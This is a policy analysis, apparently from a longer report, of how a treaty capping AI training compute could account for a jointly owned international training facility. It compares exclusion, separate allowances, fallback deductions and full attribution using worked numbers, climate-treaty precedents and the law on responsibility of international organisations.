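The agreement allows exceptions by purpose. Its technical body could permit larger runs for activities that its director judged safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology, and either the United States or China could veto the decision. Kyoto's accounting rules also exclude UN operations based on their purpose, but each government decides for itself what qualifies. MIRI's version leaves less room for abuse, although it also sets no total for the exempt runs.

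Existing owners would keep their chips. Governments would have to ensure that any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, was in a declared and monitored facility. Some owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. One building could then hold machines from many owners, and perhaps from several countries, even if no one had planned a joint project.

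Each state would submit a register of the clusters within its jurisdiction and update it at least every 90 days. Among these proposals, this comes closest to an attribution rule, and it assigns clusters to states by location. But the register records machines rather than the FLOP they perform, and no state has a maximum against which to check its register.

The treaty drafts also define the unit of compute differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, which are calculations on numbers stored as 32 binary digits. Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the operations performed, whichever is higher. Either definition works for a ban, as long as the threshold is set to match it. A ledger that adds up runs from many countries and types of chip would need a single definition.

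The effect of a FLOP, unlike that of a tonne of CO2, also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a shared facility with the same yearly allowance in 2030 as in 2027 could train models that would have needed 27 times the allowance in 2027. Negotiators would have to reduce the allowance every year to keep its effect constant, or accept that the facility would become more powerful without using more compute.

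### Joint projects that would train more

Some proposals for a shared project aim to speed up its training, at least at first. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. The United States and eight allies, including the UK, Japan and the Netherlands, would found the "Intelsat for AGI", which would hire one or more companies to develop the AI.

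The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Countries that followed the rules would together receive 10%, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Profits and votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have no votes. Half of the project's computing power would be on US territory and half in other founding countries.

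According to the plan's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. But the attached draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the model won't be able to automate much of AI research. Most decisions need only a simple majority, and approving an outside run isn't listed as an exception, so the United States could apparently approve its own companies' runs without any other country's support.

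The project would have no compute limit. Forethought suggests it fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to build a lead that would let it slow down at critical moments. The project would also set the compute threshold for everyone else. ICAO has a similar double role with offset credits.

Forethought doesn't use the ownership shares to attribute compute, although they could serve as a rule for doing so. That rule would attribute 15% of the project's compute to the eight smaller founders, compared with half under a rule based on location.

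Forethought also proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project. If the project used more compute than planned, that alone would not give any government a reason to use the switches, because none of that compute would count against the government's own limit.

An earlier plan would restrict training outside the shared facility by limiting the supply of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, with its computing clusters in the United States. Chip makers would sell their most advanced products to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them to nobody else. The plan would not formally ban other developers from training large models, and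 they could still train smaller ones.

After using a generation of chips for its largest runs, the partnership could pass them on to licensed companies or public bodies in the member states. Under a treaty with quotas, those chips would then move from the shared facility's account to a national one while still in use. Belfield's plan has no rule for this because it has no accounts. It does suggest an outside supervisor, an International AI Agency modelled on the UN's nuclear agency, which would at least separate the body that trains the models from the one that checks them.

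### Pooling computers without a cap

For mid-sized countries, the main problem is having too little compute. Two proposals address this without depending on a compute cap. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. It proposes that countries other than the United States and China build frontier models together. Uppsala University (2026) made a similar case, arguing that a partnership would reduce dependence on foreign systems and give its members a say in safety.

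The partnership in the Oxford memo would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, and could also link existing national computers. It might rent some capacity at first, but would try to avoid machines in non-member countries or owned by foreign companies. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff. A note to the memo suggests that their access and licensing rights could grow with their contributions, following the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

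If computers are linked across borders, one training run could take place in several countries at once. A per-run limit would then be harder to apply, because each part might fall below the threshold and inspectors would have to recognise the parts as a single run. A national ledger based on location would be easier to apply, because each country would count the work done on machines in its territory and nobody would have to decide where one run ended and another began.

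EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, is a working example of contribution-based sharing. The EU and participating states use it to buy and run supercomputers together. Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes it in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* as a pool of publicly funded computing capacity for broad access. One of its machines, Jupiter in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips, according to Abecassis and colleagues.

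Under the EuroHPC regulation, the EU's share of the time on a machine depends on its share of the cost. The participating states that paid for the rest divide the remaining time according to their contributions. Someone therefore has to record who is entitled to how much time, and operators have to track use so that no group takes more than its share.

These shares entitle each country to hours on a machine, but using or not using those hours doesn't affect its progress towards any limit or target. Negotiators could fairly easily count the states' shares against national limits, but the EU's own portion would be harder to assign. If the EU paid for half of a machine, the states' shares would account for only half of its time, and researchers from many countries can apply to use the other half. A treaty would have to give the EU its own quota, trace each user to a country, or leave that half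 out of every quota.

Garrido-Merchán draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. She found that lasting arrangements tend to match what members may take with what they contribute. EuroHPC's rule fits this pattern and stops one member from free-riding on the others, but it does not limit the members' combined use, which is what would matter under a global training cap. A dozen states could divide a computing centre's time fairly while its total compute grew every year.

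### Why quotas are missing

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, including MIRI's. It lists no national quota for training compute. The thresholds it discusses are either an amount of compute, in FLOP, or a processing speed, in FLOP per second. The measure closest to a worldwide total is a cap on chip production, which two of the eight proposals include. This would limit how much computing capacity the world can add, but would not divide it among countries.

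Most of these proposals are meant to prevent a single dangerous model, which is a good reason to prefer per-run limits to quotas. A quota alone would not prevent such a model, because a country could use its whole quota on one enormous run. A treaty would need quotas only if it were also meant to slow AI development as a whole or to share out the right to train.

Quotas would also need better measurement, since they require a running total for each country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering among the tools that the international proposals rely on but that are not yet adequate. Until those tools are good enough, governments would have to depend on inspections and operators' reports.

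Much of the information needed to count compute would be available anyway. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, seven of the eight proposals would register chip locations, and five would require reports on how much compute operators use. If states adopted those measures without quotas, compute would be treated much like bunker fuel, whose emissions governments report but don't have to count toward their national targets.

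More is publicly known about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of them to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. A ledger based on ownership might therefore be easier to start than one based on location. That advantage would shrink once states had to declare their data centres, as in MIRI's agreement.

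None of these plans sets quotas, so none contains a separate allowance in the strict sense. MAGIC would give its laboratory an exemption, which would let it exceed a limit without specifying by how much. A separate allowance would be stricter because it would cap the facility's compute. But it would exist alongside national quotas, and negotiators would have to decide what happens if the facility exceeds it, a question that doesn't arise under the existing proposals.

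None of the proposals appears to compare shared compute with the fuel used in international aviation and shipping, either. They cite nuclear treaties, CERN, Intelsat, Airbus and the Joint Strike Fighter, a US-led programme to develop a combat aircraft with allies. These are precedents for building something expensive together or for keeping a dangerous technology from spreading.

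## Four ways to count a shared facility, with numbers

None of the published proposals combines national quotas with a shared facility, so this example is invented. A treaty caps training worldwide at 100 units of compute a year, where a unit is a fixed number of FLOP. Its three parties, A, B and C, jointly own a facility and are entitled to 50%, 30% and 20% of its computing time. They planned for the facility to use 10 units this year, but it uses 14. All three parties use their full national quotas, so no unused quota offsets the extra 4 units.

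### The same overrun under four rules

The simplest rule leaves the facility outside the cap, as climate treaties do with bunker fuel. A, B and C have quotas of 50, 30 and 20 units, which add up to 100. The facility uses another 14, so the world uses 114. Even if the facility had kept to its planned 10 units, the total would have been 110.

Under a separate allowance inside the cap, the treaty first reserves 10 units for the facility, then divides the other 90 into quotas of 45, 27 and 18. Britain once similarly left headroom for ships and aircraft. But the facility uses 14 units, so the world uses 104. A, B and C have all kept within their quotas, and none of them is responsible for the extra 4 units.

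Negotiators could add a fallback rule that makes the members repay an overrun. The treaty would deduct the 4 units from next year's quotas according to the access shares, taking 2 from A, 1.2 from B and 0.8 from C. The world would still use 104 units this year. Next year's quotas would be 43, 25.8 and 17.2, or 86 in total. If the facility returns to 10 units, the world would use 96 next year, and the two years would average 100. A corresponding adjustment under CORSIA similarly changes a state's account because of something that happened outside it.

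Full attribution gives the facility no allowance of its own. The quotas are again 50, 30 and 20, and the treaty counts the facility's 14 units against its members' quotas as 7, 4.2 and 2.8. That leaves the members 86 units for training at home, and the world uses 100 in total.

This result depends on the members learning of the overrun in time to cut their own training. Suppose they had already used 45, 27 and 18 units at home when the facility's final figure arrived. The world would again have used 104 units, but A would be 2 units over its quota, B 1.2 and C 0.8, so all three would be in breach.

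| Design | Quotas of A, B and C | Used at home | Used by the facility | World total | Who owes the extra 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the cap | 50, 30, 20 | 100 | 14 | 114 | Nobody |
| Separate allowance | 45, 27, 18 | 90 | 14 | 104 | Nobody |
| Allowance with fallback | 45, 27, 18 | 90 | 14 | 104 | All three, next year |
| Full attribution | 50, 30, 20 | 86 | 14 | 100 | All three, this year |

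If the facility had used 10 units as planned, every design except the one outside the cap would have left A, B and C with 45, 27 and 18 units for training at home and a world total of 100, so the choice between those designs matters only if the facility's use differs from the plan.

### Moving work to the facility

Leaving the facility outside the cap also gives its members a reason to use it more. Suppose A moves 5 units of training from its own data centres to the facility, then fills the freed quota with new runs at home. A still reports 50 units, but the facility's use rises to 19 and the world's to 119. The airlines in the earlier example did the same when they moved aircraft from domestic to foreign routes. Moving a training run is easier, because a developer mostly has to copy code and data to another site.

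Under a separate allowance, the operator should refuse the extra work or displace work from B and C to make room for it. If the operator accepts the extra work without making room, the world total rises by the same 5 units, and again no state is responsible for them.

The fallback rule and full attribution both count an increase against the members, but not necessarily against the member that caused it. Dividing A's 5 extra units by access share takes 2.5 units from A, 1.5 from B and 1 from C. A therefore does 2.5 units more training than before, while B and C together lose 2.5. CORSIA's formula spreads the cost of extra fuel in much the same way. Counting each state's actual use would remove A's gain but would require more detailed records.

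### A facility that keeps growing

Growth is the other pressure. If the facility's use starts at 10 units and grows by 30% a year, it reaches 13 units after one year, 16.9 after two and 37.1 after five. With this growth, the designs produce very different totals.

| Design | World total in year five |
|---|---|
| Outside the cap | 137.1 |
| Separate allowance, not enforced | 127.1 |
| Allowance with fallback | 108.6 |
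| Full attribution | 100 |

The fallback rule does not bring the total back to 100 because each deduction comes a year late. The deduction in year five covers the overrun of year four, but by then the facility has grown by another 8.6 units. If the treaty added a penalty and deducted 1.3 units for each unit of overrun, as Kyoto's compliance rules did for tonnes, the total would stay at 103 every year, because that rate happens to match the facility's growth.

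Full attribution keeps the total at 100, but by year five it leaves only 62.9 units for training at home. The members would probably stop the facility's growth well before then. If the facility is outside the cap, they don't have this reason to stop it.

A growth rate of 30% is modest for this industry. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. The largest single site grew even faster. According to Epoch AI, it went from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 690,000 in March 2026, which is a factor of about 3.5 each year. If the facility's use grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach 156 units in year three, more than the whole global cap.

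### What a unit could mean in hardware

To give the units a physical size, suppose the planned 10 units equal one year of computation by the earlier cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. That cluster performed about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so it would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 in a year.

One unit is then about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the global cap is 1.3 × 10^28. To use 14 units, the operator could install another 40,000 chips, or keep the same chips and raise their utilisation from 40% to 56%, which might take only better software and less idle time. The difference matters for enforcement because outsiders can see a new building but not how heavily the chips inside are used.

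An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic runs at close to 10^15 FLOP per second, so the invented facility has roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses to compare data centres. The largest training run with a reasonably firm public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI). Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in 2025. The facility could repeat that training run in 145 days.

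Newer models have probably taken more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that the company trained Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP. That would take the facility about nine and a half months. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. Extrapolation from Grok 4 at that rate would put the largest run at the end of 2026 near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take the facility about four years.

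Real clusters are also now larger than those in the example. The leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The largest now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.11 million (Epoch AI). If Colossus 2 only trained models for a year at 40% utilisation, it would use 111 units, more than the invented cap for the whole world. A real treaty that set its cap near present use would need much larger units, though the proportions in the example would stay the same.

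Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is closer in size to the invented facility. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects that it will have 141,000 in early 2028, while its capital cost rises from $6.4 billion to $13.3 billion. Governments would notice an expansion like that long before the facility used the extra chips.

### Why a fixed allowance buys more every year

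Even if the facility never used more than 10 units, it could train stronger models every year as methods and data improve. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data. The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite is one of several estimates.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate that matters most in the pool is for the compute needed to run a model, not train one, so it fits a training allowance imperfectly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* covers training compute and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

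| Yearly gain | What 10 units would be worth after three years, in today's units | Allowance that would keep capability constant after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Tadepalli, low end) | 35 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 times (Tadepalli, central) | 158 | 0.63 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI, best guess) | 10,000 | 0.01 |

At Tadepalli's central rate, three years of algorithmic progress would have a much larger effect than the extra 4 units in the example. To keep the allowance's effect constant, negotiators would have to cut it by 60% a year. National quotas would need the same cut, so algorithmic progress is not a reason to prefer them to a separate allowance.

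The highest figures are open to doubt because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and models can do well on benchmarks without being equally good at real work. Some new methods also save more compute in larger runs. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer, the standard design for language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some measured progress therefore comes from scaling up methods that developers already had, and a facility that could not scale up would gain less.

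*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs. Over the period it covers, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods that all developers shared made training only 7.5 times more efficient. But it also found that one developer could need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. If the members brought their best methods to the facility, its 10 units might achieve more than 10 units spread across their national laboratories.

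Countries could also use the facility's models to get more out of their national quotas. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If the facility spent 10 units on a model and A could distil it as efficiently, A would need only 0.3 units of its own quota. The ledger would show only those 0.3 units if the facility were outside the cap, but would also include the original 10 if it were inside.

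*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year. Barnett would slow this progress by restricting research that makes AI more capable in general. He concedes that this would be hard to verify, since it might involve tracking and interviewing researchers, and governments could refuse inspectors access to classified programmes.

### What inspectors would have to measure

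Every design requires metering national training, but the designs differ in what inspectors must know about the facility. If the facility is outside the cap, inspectors only need to know which machines belong to it. Even that could cause disputes, because A might install its own chips in the same building and call them part of the facility.

A separate allowance requires one figure, the facility's total training compute for the year. Calculating it means separating training from inference (running finished models), which uses the same chips but isn't covered by the cap. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and later move to tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips. Barnett warns that states might not trust such monitoring. They could then demand to see everything the chips run or, as a last resort, have the chips switched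 off.

The treaty would also have to define training compute. As Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains, the term usually means only the final run that produces a model. OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, but the total including experiments was probably larger. If the meter covered only final runs, the facility could report 10 units of compute while using much more.

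The fallback rule needs the same yearly total, but inspectors have to settle it before the next year's quotas take effect. Full attribution by access share needs more frequent readings, perhaps monthly, so that members can adjust their own training before the year ends, but it doesn't need a finer meter either.

Attribution by actual use is more demanding, because the operator has to record which state each job was for. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the owner of the chips there, and Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as the users. Such arrangements are common enough that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute a developer uses separately from the compute it owns. Commercial operators need some record of use to bill their customers, so a shared facility could probably keep one too. But if researchers from all three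 states train a model together, the members would still need to agree on how to divide the compute it used.

### What each design costs in negotiation

Leaving the facility outside the cap is the easiest design to agree on, because no state gives up any quota for it. Negotiators would mainly have to decide what work the facility may do. The drawback is that bringing the facility under the cap later would mean taking back compute that the members had got used to.

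With a separate allowance, A, B and C give up 5, 3 and 2 units of quota at the start. In this example, each state gets the use of as many units as it gives up, because access shares match quotas. If the access shares were 20, 30 and 50%, A would give up 5 units for the use of 2, while C would give up 2 for the use of 5. A fourth state with a quota but no access to the facility would question any cut to its quota.

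The fallback rule also gives members a reason to argue about control. C would lose 0.8 units because of an overrun that A might have wanted and C might have opposed. Before accepting that, C would probably ask for a veto over extra use or for a rule that counts an overrun against the state responsible. The members would also have to settle who is legally responsible for an overrun, separately from whose quota shrinks.

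Full attribution requires agreement on an attribution rule, which could be very difficult for data centres in general. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment, which the study uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for projects accounting for 36% of the investment. The host country, the operator's home country and the users' home country may all claim jurisdiction over the same building, but they would be less eager to claim its compute if that used up their quotas.

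A shared facility avoids much of this, because its members have to agree on access shares anyway and can use them for the ledger. Their objection to the incentive would be harder to answer. A unit of training at the facility would use as much quota as a unit at home, so a state might prefer to keep its compute under its own control. US negotiators made a similar argument for leaving peacekeeping fuel out of national totals. The objection is weaker for a state like C if the facility can train models too large for C's own data centres.

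## Which causes of the gap would carry over to AI compute

Emissions from international shipping and aviation stayed outside national totals for several reasons, only some of which would apply to a computing centre jointly owned by states. No binding cap on AI compute exists, so the comparison relies on a hypothetical treaty for AI. The last column of the table is a judgement of how strongly each cause would apply.

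| Cause of the gap | Ships and aircraft | Shared AI facility | Strength for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity happens outside any state's territory | Much of the fuel burns on or above the high seas | The machines stand in a known building | Weak |
| Poor data | Many governments lacked fuel statistics | The operator can meter the chips, but has to separate training from other work | Weak |
| Responsibility and remedies negotiated in different places | The UNFCCC had one subject, ICAO and the IMO the other | One treaty could settle both | Weak, unless negotiators postpone the facility |
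| The charge can move | Ships refuel elsewhere or change flag | The site stays put, but members can send it more work | Medium |
| No agreed attribution rule | Governments studied eight options and chose none | Members have access shares, but the host and the operator may be from other states | Medium |
| Growth benefits those who set the limit | Trade and tourism depend on cheap transport | Members would own the facility, use it and vote on its allowance | Strong |
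| One body has conflicting jobs | ICAO vets offset credits and promotes their supply | The facility's operator might also police everyone else | Strong, but avoidable |

### A fixed site and known members

A declared computing centre is much easier to control than a fleet. Koopmanschap and Barten expect existing technical proposals to be enough for chips already in monitored buildings, and see finding undeclared chips as the hardest part of enforcement. As a last resort, the operator could cut the power to a whole site from a single point, which nobody can do to tens of thousands of merchant ships.

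This advantage is greatest if the facility is a single site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips in different places can work together on one training run. A facility spread over several countries would therefore need one account for all its sites.

The membership problem is also smaller for AI compute. Kyoto gave industrial countries a duty to carry out through agencies where they were a minority. The founders of a shared computing centre could all be parties to the treaty that sets the cap, and the same treaty could set the national quotas and the centre's limit. Faber and Rensma explain that a government may refuse to accept the extra emissions at all if it doesn't know what policy instruments it will have or how those emissions will change its target, because it can't quantify the risk. If all the numbers were in one treaty,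 each government could work out its burden before signing. But negotiators in a hurry could still finish the quotas first and leave the centre to a later agreement, much as climate negotiators did with bunker fuel.

A treaty among states does not automatically bind an organisation with its own legal personality, which is why the EU's Court of Justice found that ICAO's founding treaty did not bind the EU. A cap treaty would likewise not automatically bind a facility of this kind, but the facility could join as a party, since international organisations can conclude treaties. Alternatively, the facility's members could write the limit into its charter. That would be simpler, but they might later amend the charter without asking the treaty's other parties.

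### Where data centres are and who controls them

A ship's flag is a poor guide to who controls the ship. In 2007, according to figures Faber and Rensma compiled, ships with a combined capacity of 55 million tonnes flew the Greek flag, while Greek owners controlled 170 million tonnes of capacity. Panama had the largest register, at 232 million tonnes, but was not among the ten largest shipowning countries.

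Data centres show a similar split. Richardson and colleagues compiled a sample of 775 projects outside the United States. Companies from the host country were the confirmed operators of projects representing only 11% of the investment. US companies operated projects representing 48% of the total, and 56% of the investment in projects reported to involve AI.

International law gives both the host state and the operator's home state a claim. The host can regulate what happens in its territory under the territorial principle, and the home state can regulate its own citizens and companies abroad under the nationality principle.

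The choice between them would greatly change the American account. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They then add the share of foreign capacity that US companies operate:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

This sum gives an estimate of how far US jurisdiction could reach. Using it as an attribution rule would attribute about 54% of the world's capacity to the United States by location and about 76% by operator, assuming that US companies run the centres in the United States. The difference is more than a fifth of the world total.

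These figures are rough. The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and include planned centres. Because many projects have no known operator, the American share of the sample could be well above 48%. But Chinese projects are probably underreported, which would make the estimated American share of the world total too high.

Even so, the politics would differ from those of shipping. The choice of a shipping rule mattered a great deal to a few small flag states and ports, but little to China and the United States. The choice of a compute rule would matter most to the United States, which has the most AI capacity and would presumably prefer to count by location. Many host countries would prefer to count by operator, because under a location rule they would use up quota on machines that a foreign company runs, perhaps for foreign customers. That preference would be awkward for governments that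 have promoted domestic data centres as a source of national control, as India and the European Commission have.

A shared facility is an easier case because its members need access shares anyway. Control of the facility may still not match those shares. Suppose A, B and C put their facility in a fourth state, D, and hire an American company to run it. Attribution by access share would count the facility's compute against A, B and C, but D could send in inspectors and the United States could give orders to the company. If the facility exceeded its allowance, the states held responsible for the excess might not be the ones best able to stop it. The members could reduce this problem by keeping a contractual right to halt training and getting D to agree in advance to enforce it.

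### Pressure to grow

Governments that run a shared facility would have more reason to let it grow than most governments have to let shipping grow. They would pay for the machines, use them and vote on how much they could be used, whereas a shipping ministry usually regulates companies that its government doesn't own.

The cost of the cluster adds to the pressure. According to Belfield, building a computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as a frontier training run on it. Members would already have paid for the cluster by the time they argued about the allowance, so another run would look cheap. They could use spare chips to run finished models, which the cap wouldn't cover, but at a facility built for training, people would probably be waiting to train more models.

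Whether states resist a larger allowance for the facility depends on where the extra compute comes from. If the global cap stays at 100 units and the facility's allowance rises from 10 to 12, national quotas have to shrink by a total of 2. States with a quota but no access to the facility would object. If the parties raise the cap to 102 instead, no state loses quota and the objection largely disappears, although the world does more training. Governments have already relaxed a limit they set for aviation, the CORSIA baseline.

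The operator might also become the inspector, because its engineers would know how to read the meters and governments might not want to pay for a second expert body. Miotti's draft treaty would give one agency both enforcement and research, while Belfield's plan separates them. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically feasible, leaving open who would run the controls, what would trigger a response to a violation and how states would settle disputes. If the facility ran the controls, it would have to report its own overruns, and it could use inspections to hold back national laboratories that compete with it. Independent inspectors who reported to all the treaty's parties would avoid both problems and would cost little compared with the machines.

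### Where compute is the harder case

Negotiators have time to correct small errors in limiting carbon emissions. If the world emitted 4% more fossil CO2 than planned in one year, the excess would be about 1.5 billion tonnes. That is less than 1% of the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C, and governments could make up for it with deeper cuts over the following years.

The facility's overrun in the three-party example was also 4% of the cap. At 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP per unit, the 4 extra units are 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly enough for one training run the size of Grok 4's. If a single model is the danger, the model from that run could do harm as soon as someone used it or it escaped control, and a deduction from next year's quotas would come too late. A yearly account would therefore also need a limit on individual runs, which inspectors would have to apply before training started.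 If the aim is only to slow AI development as a whole, deducting the excess a year later works almost as well for compute as for carbon.

Compute also has no obvious equivalent of an offset credit. Removing a tonne of CO2 can cancel the effect of emitting one, but no project can undo a training run. Deleting the model might come close if nobody had copied it, trained another model on its output or learned much from making it. States could sell each other unused quota, but that is trading under a cap rather than offsetting, because the seller gives up part of its own right to train. A credit for "avoided training" would depend on guessing what a developer would otherwise have done, and many carbon credits have the same weakness.

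Airlines can buy credits and keep flying. Without offsets for compute, a facility over its allowance would have to train less or obtain quota from a state. This is an advantage because either step would show up in an account that somebody controls, but it would also leave members with no cheap way to correct an honest mistake.

The biggest difference arises if the shared facility has a monopoly on large runs, as in the MAGIC proposal. Most CO2 emissions still count towards some national total, but with a monopoly, most AI compute could fall outside the national totals. Suppose the facility is allowed 80 of the 100 units and the national quotas add up to 20. If the facility exceeds its allowance by 30%, it uses 24 extra units. The members couldn't repay that from next year's quotas even if they stopped all training at home, because they have only 20 units to give up. The quotas would then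 matter much less than who governs the facility and whether anyone outside it can stop a run.

### The case for a separate allowance

Supporters of a separate allowance have three good arguments. It lets states start a joint project without first settling which of them the compute belongs to. It can reserve computing power for countries that would otherwise have almost none. It may also make an agreement possible when requiring full attribution would prevent one.

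The access argument responds to a real shortage. Garrido-Merchán describes a "compute divide" in which academic researchers, smaller firms and most of the world's population have orders of magnitude less capacity than a few frontier developers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds that the cost of developing AI is a structural barrier to participation, particularly for institutions in developing countries. It recommends public computing facilities with mandates to serve those countries, with development banks helping to pay for access. The facilities would prioritize uses in the public interest, under published criteria and independent review.

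A separate allowance could help small states train a model together. Suppose ten states have annual quotas of 0.3 units each and want to train a model that takes 4 units. Under full attribution, they could not train it that year even if they used their entire quotas, because they have only 3 units combined. They could train it if the facility had its own allowance and reserved 4 units for them.

But the treaty could also give each of the ten states a quota of 0.7 units and let them pool their quotas. They would then have 7 units, enough for the joint model and all the training they could do before. The world total would be the same if the extra 4 units came from the facility's allowance, and every unit would count against a state. Small states mainly lack machines, and a quota is only permission to use machines. A shared facility would supply the machines under either accounting method. How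 much time small states got on them would depend on the access rules. Under EuroHPC's rule, for example, the states that contribute most get the most time.

The argument about attribution is also weaker than it looks. Giving the shared facility its own allowance avoids a dispute over only one site, whose members have already agreed on shares. It would leave the harder disputes over thousands of commercial sites, because a treaty with national quotas needs a rule for every other data centre that serves foreign customers or has a foreign operator.

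Kyoto is some evidence that an exception can make a treaty possible, because insisting on a rule for attributing international aviation and shipping emissions to countries could plausibly have delayed the treaty or reduced support for it. But negotiators could have capped each sector's total emissions without such a rule. Kyoto is therefore better evidence for postponing attribution than for leaving an activity without an enforceable limit.

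The record since then suggests that an exception is hard to fix later. The UNFCCC still has no attribution rule almost three decades after Kyoto, and even Britain will start counting its share of these emissions only in 2033, 25 years after the law that left them out. That wait would be far too long for AI, because a fixed amount of training compute achieves much more each year.

### Who answers in law for an overrun

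If the treaty does not cover overruns, the other parties would have to rely on general international law. The main text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011). The commission is a UN body of legal experts that codifies international law and proposes new rules.

The articles apply to organisations that states create under international law and that have their own legal personality. They would generally not cover an ordinary company owned by several governments. An organisation is responsible when it breaches an obligation that binds it, so a shared facility that had never accepted the cap would not be responsible for exceeding it. A facility that had accepted the cap and then exceeded it would owe reparation, but it would have no national quota to lose, and its money would come mostly from its members.

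Those members would not normally be responsible, because membership alone is not enough. Under Article 62, a member is responsible for an organisation's wrongful act if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility. British judges took a similar view in the 1980s, when creditors of the International Tin Council tried to recover its debts from its member governments. The judges found no rule of international law that made the members liable.

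Article 61 is the main safeguard against states that use an organisation to avoid their obligations. It applies when the organisation has competence in an area where a member state has an obligation. The state is responsible if it uses that competence to get around the obligation, by causing the organisation to do something that would have been a breach if the state had done it. This holds even if the organisation did nothing unlawful. In the commission's 2006 debates, one commission member said that powerful states were increasingly trying to manipulate organisations into committing wrongful acts, according to a United Nations record.

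The three-party example shows the kind of conduct Article 61 would cover. Suppose the facility is outside the cap, and A moves 5 units of training there so that it can fill its own quota of 50 with new runs. The facility's competence covers AI training, A caused the extra use, and A would have broken its limit if it had done all 55 units at home. "Circumvention" also implies an intention to avoid the obligation, which the new runs at home would help to prove. But A would have a serious defence, because the parties knowingly left the facility outside the cap and A could say it was using the treaty as they wrote it. Article 64 could strengthen that defence, because it gives priority to special rules, including an organisation's own rules on relations with its members.

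Now suppose the facility has a separate allowance of 10 units and uses 14 because its engineers found a way to keep the chips busier. No member planned or requested this. The commission's commentary excludes unintended results, so Article 61 would not make A, B or C responsible. But accountability gaps usually grow this way, through many ordinary decisions that were not meant to evade a limit.

Courts have supported the principle behind Article 61 more often than they have applied it against a state. The European Court of Human Rights has said that states can't escape their human rights obligations by transferring powers to an organisation, but it found no breach by the states in the three cases the commission discusses, which involved the European Space Agency, the European Community and NATO. By contrast, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found in a 2015 advisory opinion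 that when an organisation with exclusive competence over fisheries makes an access agreement, only the organisation, not its member states, is liable for breaching it. Members of a facility with a monopoly on large runs might similarly argue that only the facility is liable.

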